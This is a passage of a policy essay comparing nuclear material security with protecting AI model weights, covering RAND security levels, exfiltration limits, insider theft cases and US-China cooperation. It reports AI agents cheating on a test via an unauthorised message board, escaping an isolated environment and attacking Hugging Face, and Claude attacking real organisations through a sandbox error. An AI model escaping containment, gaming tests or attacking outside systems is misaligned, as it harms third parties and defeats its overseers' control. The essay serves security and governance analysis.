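The limit acts as a barrier, like the steel grille in the reactor's store, but it also gives the defenders more chances to notice the theft. If a daily review of traffic has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the transfer, eighteen reviews have a combined chance of about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18). A transfer that lasts 27 minutes would face one review at most, probably after it had finished. The 85 per cent figure assumes that the reviews are independent. If the analyst overlooks the traffic every day for the same reason, perhaps because it looks like a routine backup, eighteen reviews are no more likely to detect the transfer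 than one.

A developer can strictly limit outgoing data and still serve customers, because text takes up little capacity. If an average word with its space takes six bytes, 10 megabits a second can carry about 200,000 words, enough for 4,000 people each receiving 50 words a second. A developer with 400,000 simultaneous users would need a hundred times the capacity, and a thief who could use all of it would copy the model out in 4.4 hours. The developer can reduce this risk by dividing the model's copies among separate groups of computers, each with its own limit. Images and video need much more capacity than text. Engineers also have to move whole models between data centres, which requires a separate route with its own approvals.

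RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit. An intruder who controls the network might be able to switch off a limit set in software.

The barrier has other weaknesses. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can store each number less precisely. If this shrinks the files to a quarter of their size, copying them out would take 4.6 days instead of 18.5. An employee could also carry 2 terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive, which is why RAND recommends routine sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3 and banning devices near the weights at SL4. The limit also does little against distillation, because the thief takes answers that the developer intended to send out.

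### From levels to detailed controls

RAND meant its 2024 benchmarks to inform security teams, and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns the third level into 262 controls. RAND adapted them from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue and aimed them at 31 attack routes it considered highly feasible. It designed the controls to be introduced in stages over six to twelve months.

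A detailed list makes inspection easier, because an auditor can check whether two people must approve a sensitive action more readily than whether the company is "secure against insiders". But a developer could have all 262 controls and still leave its alarms unchecked, as the guards at Y-12 did. The controls also take time to put in place, so a developer that starts only after finding that a new model is dangerous could leave the weights under weaker protection for most of a year.

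A standard for SL5, the security level that covers attacks by the strongest states, appeared in May 2026. That level and the one that covers criminals and insiders now both have more detailed guidance.

In July 2026 RAND extended the method to knowledge about how to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 routes to this knowledge and proposes five levels of protection for it. An algorithmic insight might be a technique that makes training cheaper or a model more capable. It can be present in code, messages and people's memories at once, and a thief may need only a few lines of code or a short conversation to get it, so limits on outgoing traffic are almost useless.

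The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know a complete technique. At lower levels, this builds on the ordinary rule that staff see only what they need. At the highest levels, developers might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are major sacrifices and that some might require government help and years of preparation. Researchers who can't discuss their work will also make slower progress, so a developer may reasonably decide to protect only a few insights this way.

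The report doesn't specify which insights those should be. The 2024 framework has the same gap, but the report's is harder to fill because a developer can list its models more easily than its insights.

### What thieves have taken so far

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by independent experts, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks from Meta and Mistral are consistent with this if theft means breaking into a developer's systems, since both companies had given out the weights themselves. The finding is only mildly reassuring, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, according to RAND, and a developer that did discover one might prefer not to announce it.

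Two American criminal cases have moved forward since then, and neither concerns model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The indictment accused him of uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account over about a year. He took the files a little at a time, like Smirnov at Luch, and Google's defences against outsiders did not stop him because he had authorised access.

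The other case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a conference-room television, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Prosecutors say cameras showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, checking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day. He was not authorised to enter the room. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

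Prosecutors later made broader claims, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. They allege that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also say he repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's AI tools, about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state-backed AI firm.

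Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say the government has offered no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. The original complaint did not allege spying (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

Judge Alex Tse first held Alfozan without bail and later released him on a $1 million bond (The National, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). The trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

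If the prosecutors are right, the case supports RAND's decision to extend its work beyond weights. At a modest sound quality of 32 kilobits a second, 160 hours of speech would fill about 2.3 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the 2-terabyte model in the example above. Even with outgoing traffic limited to 10 megabits a second, sending the recordings out would take only about half an hour. The device could also store them on a memory card, which whoever planted it could carry out without using OpenAI's network. A search of the room found the device, but only after weeks of recording, according to the prosecutors.

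In the dispute over bail, prosecutors argued that Alfozan might flee to Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. If the case involved stolen uranium, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material could serve as the legal basis for extradition, but governments have no equivalent agreement for AI secrets.

### Who checks the developers?

According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. This may well be true, but it is the company's account of its own systems.

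Anthropic's best-known claim also rests on the company's own judgment that it met the standard. In May 2025 it announced that it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing traffic, mainly to protect weights against sophisticated non-state attackers. The announcement did not claim SL3, because Anthropic uses its own scale of safety levels, but the intended attackers were similar.

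RAND's levels still require such judgements. RAND wrote that assessing which real systems meet its requirements is difficult and even controversial, because systems differ, experts disagree and methods of attack change. Its benchmarks for SL2 require external reviews. Those for SL3 require testing by an expert outside team with a large budget and access to the system's design and code, including tests of what an insider could do. These tests would be more demanding than a typical IPPAS mission. But the developer would hire the testers, and RAND's outline of the benchmarks includes no requirement to publish their findings.

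Representative Ro Khanna has written letters to developers, but a single member of Congress can't compel a company to answer, and a company has good reason not to describe its weak points in a public reply.

RAND accepted that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share. It also argued that developers and governments should use the same security levels, because one security team's unusual view of the dangers could have consequences far beyond its own company. A developer could also disclose who tested its defences, which class of attacker the testers imitated and whether they reached the model's weights. This would give a thief little help if the developer kept the testers' route secret.

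## The argument that protecting weights is a security problem

With RAND's levels a developer can plan how to keep thieves away from a model's weights, but the levels leave open who should check its work and how much outsiders should learn. Nuclear safety, security and safeguards each answer those questions differently. The case for choosing security, and protecting weights in the way that governments protect uranium from thieves, rests on four premises:

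1. Whoever holds the weights wants to keep them.
2. A developer can specify and test the protection of its weights without first settling whether the model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend.
3. The adversary is a third party whom all the members of the regime want to stop.
4. The weights are something that people can guard.

If all four are true, a security regime fits the protection of weights better than safety review or safeguards do.

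Premise 1 is the reason not to begin with safeguards. Inspectors check a state's accounts because the state itself may be taking the material, and a developer that wants to keep its weights has much less reason to deceive them. Premise 2 separates security from safety review. Nobody has a reliable way to establish that a model is aligned, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls misalignment an open scientific problem, so a regime that depended on solving it could be delayed for a long time. Premise 3 gives rival companies and governments a reason to help one another, because all of them lose if a criminal group obtains a dangerous model. Premise 4 is a condition for any kind of guarding, because security can't protect information that is already public, such as a formula in a textbook.

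The conclusion covers only the protection of weights. A developer could guard a model's weights perfectly and still sell its customers a dangerous product. Premises 3 and 4 face the strongest objections, because the most likely thief may be another government and a thief can copy weights without leaving a trace. The other two premises are also weaker than they look.

### Does a developer want to keep its weights badly enough?

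A developer has good reason to protect weights that cost so much to train. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, theft can damage the developer's business and its country's competitiveness. But much of the harm may fall on people who have never dealt with the developer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack using the stolen model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely.

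Suppose, for example, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A new set of controls would cost $100 million and reduce the chance of a theft this year from 10 to 6 per cent. The developer's expected saving is $40 million (4 per cent of $1 billion), so it does better not to buy the controls. The expected saving for the world as a whole, including the developer, is $400 million, four times what the controls cost.

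The developer may not even lose the full $1 billion. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a hack, in which case users and national security could suffer while the company loses nothing directly. If half of all thefts stayed secret and cost the company nothing, the controls in the example would be worth only $20 million to it. Brundage adds that a company will do research and release products more slowly if it greatly tightens its security on its own.

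The benefits also come late. Securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that reaching SL5 would take roughly five years. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. We would expect this variation if each company decided according to its own costs, though some companies may have good defences that they never mention.

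Nuclear operators face the same incentive. They pay for the guards, but other people would suffer most if somebody made a bomb from stolen uranium. Governments respond by making protection a condition of running the plant. Under the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), an operator applying for a licence should prepare a security plan that covers insiders, and the plan may include unannounced inspections by independent teams. A government could likewise require the developer in the example to buy the $100 million controls. If it required the same of every developer in the country, none would fall behind a domestic rival by complying.

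So underspending is a reason to regulate developers, but not to treat them like states under nuclear safeguards. An inspector who thinks a company is cutting corners can still learn much from its staff and records, whereas an inspector looking for diversion has to consider that both may be part of the deception.

As with reactors, governments also know more than companies do about likely attackers. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies cannot protect their unreleased models alone. Another opinion article, in War on the Rocks (2025), goes further and argues that governments should treat AI labs "like strategic national assets". Solving the problem of underspending does not require going that far, since governments regulate the guards at privately owned nuclear power plants without taking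 over the companies.

A weakness of this reply is that governments may underspend for the same reason as companies. Suppose $6 billion of the $10 billion harm would fall on other countries. A government that counted only losses at home would value the controls at $160 million. It would still require them, but it would reject equally effective controls that cost $200 million, even though they would be worth $400 million to the world. The amended Convention on physical protection partly addresses this problem by obliging governments to protect material whose theft could hurt their neighbours.

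### What a passed inspection is worth

Most protective measures do not depend on how the model behaves. An inspector can check that two people must approve any copying of the weights without knowing whether the model gives honest answers. But as with RAND's 262 controls, a developer can have the rule and still be open to attack.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how large the gap between a security rule and actual practice can be. The company ran 141,006 cybersecurity tests in which its Claude model was supposed to have no internet access. Because of an error, the model did have access in a handful of them, and it attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported for Bloomberg that the breaches went back to April and that Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it audited its testing. The rule was simple and sensible, but nobody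 had checked it by trying to open an outside website from one of the affected tests, which would probably have revealed the error at once.

A barrier that staff have set up correctly can also fail because of a flaw that nobody knew about. Finding such flaws used to depend on scarce human experts, but AI models can now do some of the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got out of an isolated test environment by combining several previously unknown flaws, even though the company had tested and validated that environment. Physical barriers go out of date more slowly. If a crew needed ten minutes to cut through a steel door last year, it will need about ten minutes this year unless cutting tools have improved.

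Nuclear regulators stage mock attacks to test whether security rules produce the intended results. An AI developer can do the same by hiring people to try to steal its weights, or by having AI models attack its systems around the clock. OpenAI is investing in the automated approach, using its models to continuously test the barriers around its research systems.

Simulated attacks are better evidence than a checklist, but a clean record is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If each attempt to reach the weights had a 14 per cent chance of success, twenty independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Twenty failures therefore only just rule out a 14 per cent success rate at the usual standard of evidence, yet at that rate a thief who made twenty attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in. It would take about 300 failures to rule out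 a success rate above 1 per cent, which is a good argument for automating the attacks.

These figures assume that thieves attack in the same ways as the testers. If all 300 tests came over the network, they don't measure whether a bribed technician could steal the weights. An AI model may repeat similar attacks, so its 300 attempts could provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones, and a better model may later find a flaw that it missed. People can also rig the tests, as the managers and guards at Y-12 did. A developer can test its protection without settling whether the model is aligned, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack it tried and goes out of date as models improve.

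Alignment does matter once the model can act inside the developer's own network, because the model, unlike uranium, could help someone steal it. The developer can still plan security without knowing whether the model is aligned, by assuming the worst. Managers can likewise apply the two-person rule without knowing which employees are loyal. But the developer must then defend against the model as one more possible adversary, already inside the network.

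### Six ways to lose control of a model

To decide which regime a case belongs to, it helps to ask whether anyone meant to release or take the weights, and whether they acted against the wishes of the people in charge.

| Case | Who acts | Closest regime |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental publication | A careless employee | Safety |
| An employee's sale | A dishonest employee | Security |
| Foreign espionage | Another government's agents | Security |
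| Seizure by the developer's own government | The state in charge | Safeguards |
| Deliberate open release | The developer | Safety |
| Unauthorised action by an AI agent | The model | Security and safety |

An engineer who copies the weights to a public server by mistake has caused an accident, and it helps to follow the safety practice of admitting mistakes quickly so that other developers can learn from them. Security staff still have a role, because the harm comes from whoever downloads the files, and because requiring a second approval or limiting outgoing traffic would stop a careless engineer as well as a thief. If somebody tricked the engineer into publishing the files, it is a security case. The IAEA would call the engineer an "unwitting insider", whom an adversary has exploited. American definitions of insider risk are often broader and, as Pistillo and colleagues explain, can include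 harm from carelessness.

A security regime most clearly fits the case of an employee who sells the weights. The developer wants to keep them, the buyer has no right to them, and measures developed to protect uranium, such as vetting and the two-person rule, apply with little change. But according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. An insider can be of any rank, including a chief executive who sells the weights without the board's knowledge.

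Foreign espionage is also a security matter for the country whose weights are stolen, because its government and the developer both want to protect them. It is harder to say whether the government behind the theft could belong to the same regime.

A security regime offers no remedy if the developer's own government seizes the weights, because that government is responsible for keeping thieves out. The nearest nuclear equivalent is diversion, which outsiders can detect only if they check the state's account independently. Safeguards are therefore a better model than security for this case, but they require an agreement about what the state may not do, and governments have not made one for AI models. Such an agreement could not simply prohibit military use, at least for the United States, whose military already runs AI models on classified networks, as Pistillo and colleagues describe. A security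 regime would still cover an official who took a copy home without authority, since that is theft.

Premise 1 is false of a developer that publishes its weights on purpose, and there is no theft to prevent. The developer may have good reasons. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open-weight AI can strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership. The remaining question is whether a particular release would be dangerous. Well-meaning people can get this wrong, and experts from other companies could help them get it right, so this case is most like safety. The experts would have to help before the release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

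### Can a model be an insider?

The sixth case involves AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Greenblatt (2026). He and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). No human had directed the attack, and some agents declined to take part. OpenAI admits that one of its teams had seen agents using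 a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the monitoring it used elsewhere was not running on these tests. It believes that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

These agents had authorised access to a test environment and used it to do things nobody had authorised, much as a dishonest employee would. The IAEA defines an insider as "an individual with authorized access" who could commit or assist a malicious act, and "individual" ordinarily means a person. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and says the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research and the AI Policy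 Network, call the insider risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Most American rules on insiders refer to a person or personnel, so they may not cover a model.

A model working inside a company may have all three advantages that the IAEA says insiders can have over outsiders, which are access, authority and knowledge. But "indistinguishable" goes too far, because many defences against insiders depend on their being human. Vetting begins with a person's identity, qualifications and former employers. A model has no career to check, although its developer can test it thousands of times in situations that nobody could stage for a job applicant. The IAEA also expects a non-violent insider to give up if there is a high chance of being identified, but there is little reason to think fear of prison restrains a model. A model cannot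 be convicted or extradited, so the Convention's criminal provisions would apply only to the people who built or used it.

Many nuclear sites plan for a single insider, but hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A two-person rule gives little protection if both "people" are copies of the same model, since they may make the same mistake. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join, so copies do not always behave alike, but relying on that would be rash.

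Intent is the hardest part of the comparison. Martin and Mercer suggest treating a model's design or instructions as its intent, but they add that harmful behaviour may emerge without appearing in either. They also warn that what looks like calculated deceit may be an unintended result of ambiguous instructions or of patterns in the training data. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if it gets past the tests and the monitoring. These measures would be sensible whether the model was scheming or confused, so security staff do not have to settle the question of intent before adopting them. The memo relies heavily on laboratory tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it acknowledges that these do not necessarily show how models will act in ordinary use.

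Treating a model as an insider therefore makes sense when deciding what it may access and who should monitor it, but this addresses only part of the problem. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the cheating, which no barrier will correct. In later tests, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, so how much the barriers have to stop depends heavily on how the model behaves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the incident also think better security controls alone will not prevent another. Correcting the training is safety work, and other developers can learn from OpenAI's published account of what went wrong.

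### How researchers have used the nuclear comparison

Many researchers compare AI with nuclear technology, but few discuss how nuclear facilities and materials are protected against theft and sabotage. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Nuclear security is not one of the four. The IAEA appears often, mainly as a possible model for an international AI agency.

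Hatz's choice of search terms may explain part of the gap. Her example terms include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", but not "nuclear security" or "physical protection". Even so, anyone writing about the physical protection of uranium would almost certainly mention the IAEA, so she would probably have found a large body of such work if it existed.

A few of the works she describes come close. Ding (2024) studied cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety and security technology with Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex technologies takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) include the protection of weights in a plan to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Sastry and colleagues (2024) observe that the risk from releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear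 parallel. Soviet spies defeated the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. From this, Ord (2022) expects that AI developers with equally good security would still leak their key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas, even where the technologies differ. The argument from the four premises requires more than this, because anyone who borrows an institution has to show that the two problems are alike in the ways that make the institution work. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a close similarity.

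*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), a December 2025 paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, is about criminals who might use AI to attack nuclear sites. It does not propose nuclear security as a model for protecting AI, so it is less relevant here than its title suggests. It draws on consultations and two online meetings, held in 2025, between nuclear security experts and AI developers. The experts thought AI would help attackers most before an attack, when they were choosing a weak target and planning, because a model can combine scattered public information about a site. Some doubted that the newest models add much to this, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. At the highest-risk sites, attackers would probably still need to get inside.

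Lackner and Kara want developers to stop their models from working out sensitive details of nuclear sites, and operators to plan for attackers who use AI. They expect the burden to fall mostly on the nuclear side, because criminals can easily remove the restrictions from an open-weight model and some developers may not add adequate ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, paid for the meetings, and this conclusion suits its members. The reasoning is still sound, because an operator can strengthen its own defences but has no control over a model that strangers have already downloaded.

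The paper also gives a reason for caution about copying nuclear security. Lackner and Kara write that "a static, checklist approach" cannot keep up with AI models that change so quickly, so nuclear security specialists have the same difficulty with inspections as AI developers. They also suggest that governments may have to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear facilities. A regulator's report that is harmless by itself may become useful to an attacker whose AI model can combine it with planning documents, satellite images and accounts of similar sites. Developers would have to decide just as carefully what to tell outsiders about how they protect their weights.

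## When the thief or saboteur is another government

The argument for a security regime depends on the thief being a third party whom every member wants to stop. This is mostly true for uranium. Governments adopted the 2005 Amendment because they feared terrorists, and none of them gains if a gang steals enough material for a bomb. It is much less true for model weights, because the most capable thieves are probably the intelligence services of the United States, China and a few other countries, and a regime without those countries would be of little use. The American and Chinese governments could each promise to protect weights at home while still trying to steal the other's.

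A visiting expert could also be a spy. If a frontier developer received something like an IPPAS mission, the visitors would have to learn who can approve a copy of the weights, how the developer limits outgoing traffic and which alarms the staff tend to ignore in order to judge its defences properly. Those details would be valuable to an intelligence service, and a visitor could memorise them.

Nuclear scientists have long had to deal with the threat of theft or sabotage by other governments. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a dinner in Washington in January 1979 at which Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, talked to a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang. Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. After leaving the laboratory, Agnew accepted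 an invitation to China on condition that he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and, with his hosts' permission, took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. American spies would have struggled to get these samples. The rock around an explosion affects how strongly the ground shakes far away, so samples can help a foreign government estimate the size of a test.

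Governments that spy on one another still share enemies. If criminals used a stolen American model to shut down hospitals, those hospitals could be in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago. Governments could therefore agree on a narrow regime in which each requires its developers to guard against criminals, terrorists and dishonest employees, prosecutes thieves, and warns the others when model weights are stolen. They would leave espionage between governments to their counterintelligence services, which already handle it. Members would not have to admit experts from a rival country, and they could exchange general advice without revealing how any developer's defences work.

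A narrow regime would leave out the most capable thieves, and it could not entirely separate theft by governments from theft by criminals, because intelligence services can lose what they hold. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking technique taken from the US National Security Agency. Weights that one government stole from another could reach criminals in the same way. Members would therefore have reason to care how well their rivals guard even stolen models, though a government seems unlikely to ask for advice on guarding them.

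### Can anyone keep out a superpower?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They consider it implausible that a developer could protect its secrets from a superpower, but they think it can keep model weights from terrorists and guard against insiders, and they would concentrate on those threats.

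Staffing is part of the difficulty. By one measure, nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Very few are likely to be spies, but a government background check can take months or years. Brundage thinks frontier American companies could not require everyone to have a security clearance, because they depend on so many non-citizens.

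Brundage still believes some weights are worth defending against states. He would give up on protecting most ideas about how to build models and concentrate on the weights. Almost nobody needs direct access to them, since even researchers can usually work through software that sends requests to the model and returns its answers. A developer could therefore keep the weights inside a data centre, let through only approved kinds and amounts of data, and pay skilled attackers to test the defences repeatedly. He wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than training an equivalent one.

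That aim doesn't require perfect security. Suppose an operation to steal a model costs $1 billion, roughly what the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost. If 80 per cent of such operations succeed, a government pays an average of $1.25 billion for each success. If better defences reduce the success rate to 20 per cent, the average rises to $5 billion, and a government that could train an equal model for $3 billion would save money by doing so. But a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips may be unable to train the model, and a government in a hurry may pay extra to save a year.

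Brundage points to the secret keys that certify websites as evidence that people can protect something valuable while using it constantly. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that decades of experience show that a cryptographic key can be used 100 million times without being revealed. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because nobody has such evidence for an AI model that answers questions sent over the internet.

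RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to withstand the attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues think no developer can stop. AI Frontiers describes the attackers as organisations of more than a thousand people that could spend years hacking a developer's network, recruiting its staff and tampering with its hardware at the same time. Nevo does not think every project needs this protection, and he expects the strictest rules to affect only the small groups who work directly with the weights. His estimate of what a defence must withstand could be right even if nobody builds one in time. The narrow regime does not depend on whether anyone does, because it requires only a defence against criminals and insiders, which Hendrycks and colleagues also think possible.

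### Which locks can rivals share?

Governments have helped their rivals with nuclear security before, but only with some technologies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in the 2024 study included in Hatz's review that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a paper and leave the rival's engineers to work out the rest. With a complex technology, engineers also need know-how that is hard to write down, so specialists from both countries must meet often to discuss how the technology would fit particular weapons or buildings. Each side then risks giving away its designs or weak points, and usually takes that risk only if the specialists have come to trust one another.

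Ding's best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, mainly to weapons stationed with its allies in Europe. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. Americans had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked, since an officer who launched one without orders might well aim it at them. The early locks were fairly simple, so the Soviet Union could benefit from the idea without seeing an American weapon. Later versions were built deep into the weapon, and explaining them required explaining much of the weapon too.

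| Rival | Technology | Trust between specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Simple locks | Little | The United States shared the idea |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Complex security systems | Built up through joint work | Extensive sharing |
| China, 1990s | Complex locks and security systems | Too little | Sharing failed |

The cases fit the theory, but they are few and differ in other ways. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, so it might have accepted help even with less contact between scientists. Complexity helps explain how much trust rivals need, but whether they get the chance to build that trust depends partly on politics.

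An invented example shows why a government might share one security measure for weights and withhold another. Suppose criminals have a 4 per cent chance this year of stealing weights from a developer in a rival country, and the theft would do $50 billion of damage to the government's own country. Sharing a security measure with the rival would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by $1 billion. If sharing has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a secret worth $20 billion, its expected cost is $200 million and sharing is worthwhile. If that chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost is $2 billion and the government would do better to withhold the measure.

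A developer can describe a simple measure, such as requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights, without revealing anything about its models. Chips that keep weights encrypted even while using them are more complex, and according to Brundage the available versions do not yet work for the largest models. Helping a rival perfect these chips could reveal chip designs and would make the rival's models harder to spy on.

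RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of permissive action links. It suggests that Americans may be safer discussing how to manage risks and report incidents than cooperating on technical work. It also argues that contacts between specialists now may make cooperation possible later, which is a reason to start them before either government has an urgent request.

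### American help in Russia

The most extensive cooperation between nuclear rivals began when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Thousands of its weapons were spread across several new countries, and guards and scientists often went unpaid. The US Congress passed a law, promoted by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that initially made up to $400 million available to help secure and dismantle the arsenal. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads.

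A related programme dealt with thefts like those Leonid Smirnov had committed at Luch. From the mid-1990s, specialists from American weapons laboratories worked with Russian colleagues at dozens of sites to install fences, radiation monitors and better accounting systems for uranium and plutonium. Russia thus allowed American experts into some of its most sensitive buildings, even though the two countries had built their nuclear arsenals mainly to deter each other.

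The original agreement expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. In December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russian officials told American officials that Russia would end most of the joint work at its sites and pay for their security itself. The fences and monitors stayed in place, but Americans could no longer check whether anyone maintained them.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar programme as a precedent for governments working together to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The programme supports the claim that rivals can cooperate against thieves, but its circumstances were unusual. The United States mainly feared what gangs might steal from a weakened Russia, and it was paying for the work. American and Chinese AI developers compete directly, and neither country needs the other's money to pay for security.

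### A centre near Beijing

Cooperation with China started later and was easier to disrupt. According to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023), the heads of the American and Chinese weapons laboratories set up an exchange programme in 1995. Its first substantial joint project was a demonstration of physical protection and material accounting at a Chinese civilian site. In 1999 a US congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox alleged that China was using the programme to spy. Independent nuclear experts disputed the charge, but it led the Chinese weapons laboratories to stop working directly with the American ones.

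Hecker rejects the wider belief that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly by stealing American secrets. He points out that China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, years before its scientists began visiting American laboratories. Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he is a former director of Los Alamos and championed the exchanges. The early tests cannot show whether China used stolen designs for later warheads, as the Cox committee claimed. But they show that a rival may be able to work out for itself what it might otherwise steal, and that blocking the exchanges would not have kept China from building a bomb.

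Civilian cooperation continued, including work to protect the 2008 Beijing Olympics against radioactive attacks. In 2011 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a nuclear security centre near Beijing. The centre, which has training facilities, laboratories and space for testing equipment, opened in 2016. According to NTI, strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear security. NTI and two Chinese organisations hosted a meeting of American and Chinese experts at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, part of a series that began in 2018. Simon Thorpe of NTI writes that the experts still agree on many points.

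Talks between experts are useful and work best on subjects that need little secrecy, but academics cannot order a power plant to change its security measures. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford University held a series of meetings with Chinese nuclear specialists on terrorist attacks, smuggling and related dangers. To avoid transferring American technology, the organisers concentrated on possible attacks and on what a defence would have to achieve. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could by then build whatever equipment it considered essential. Leading AI developers are in much the same position, and could discuss what a dishonest employee might try without showing one another their software.

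### The case for threatening sabotage

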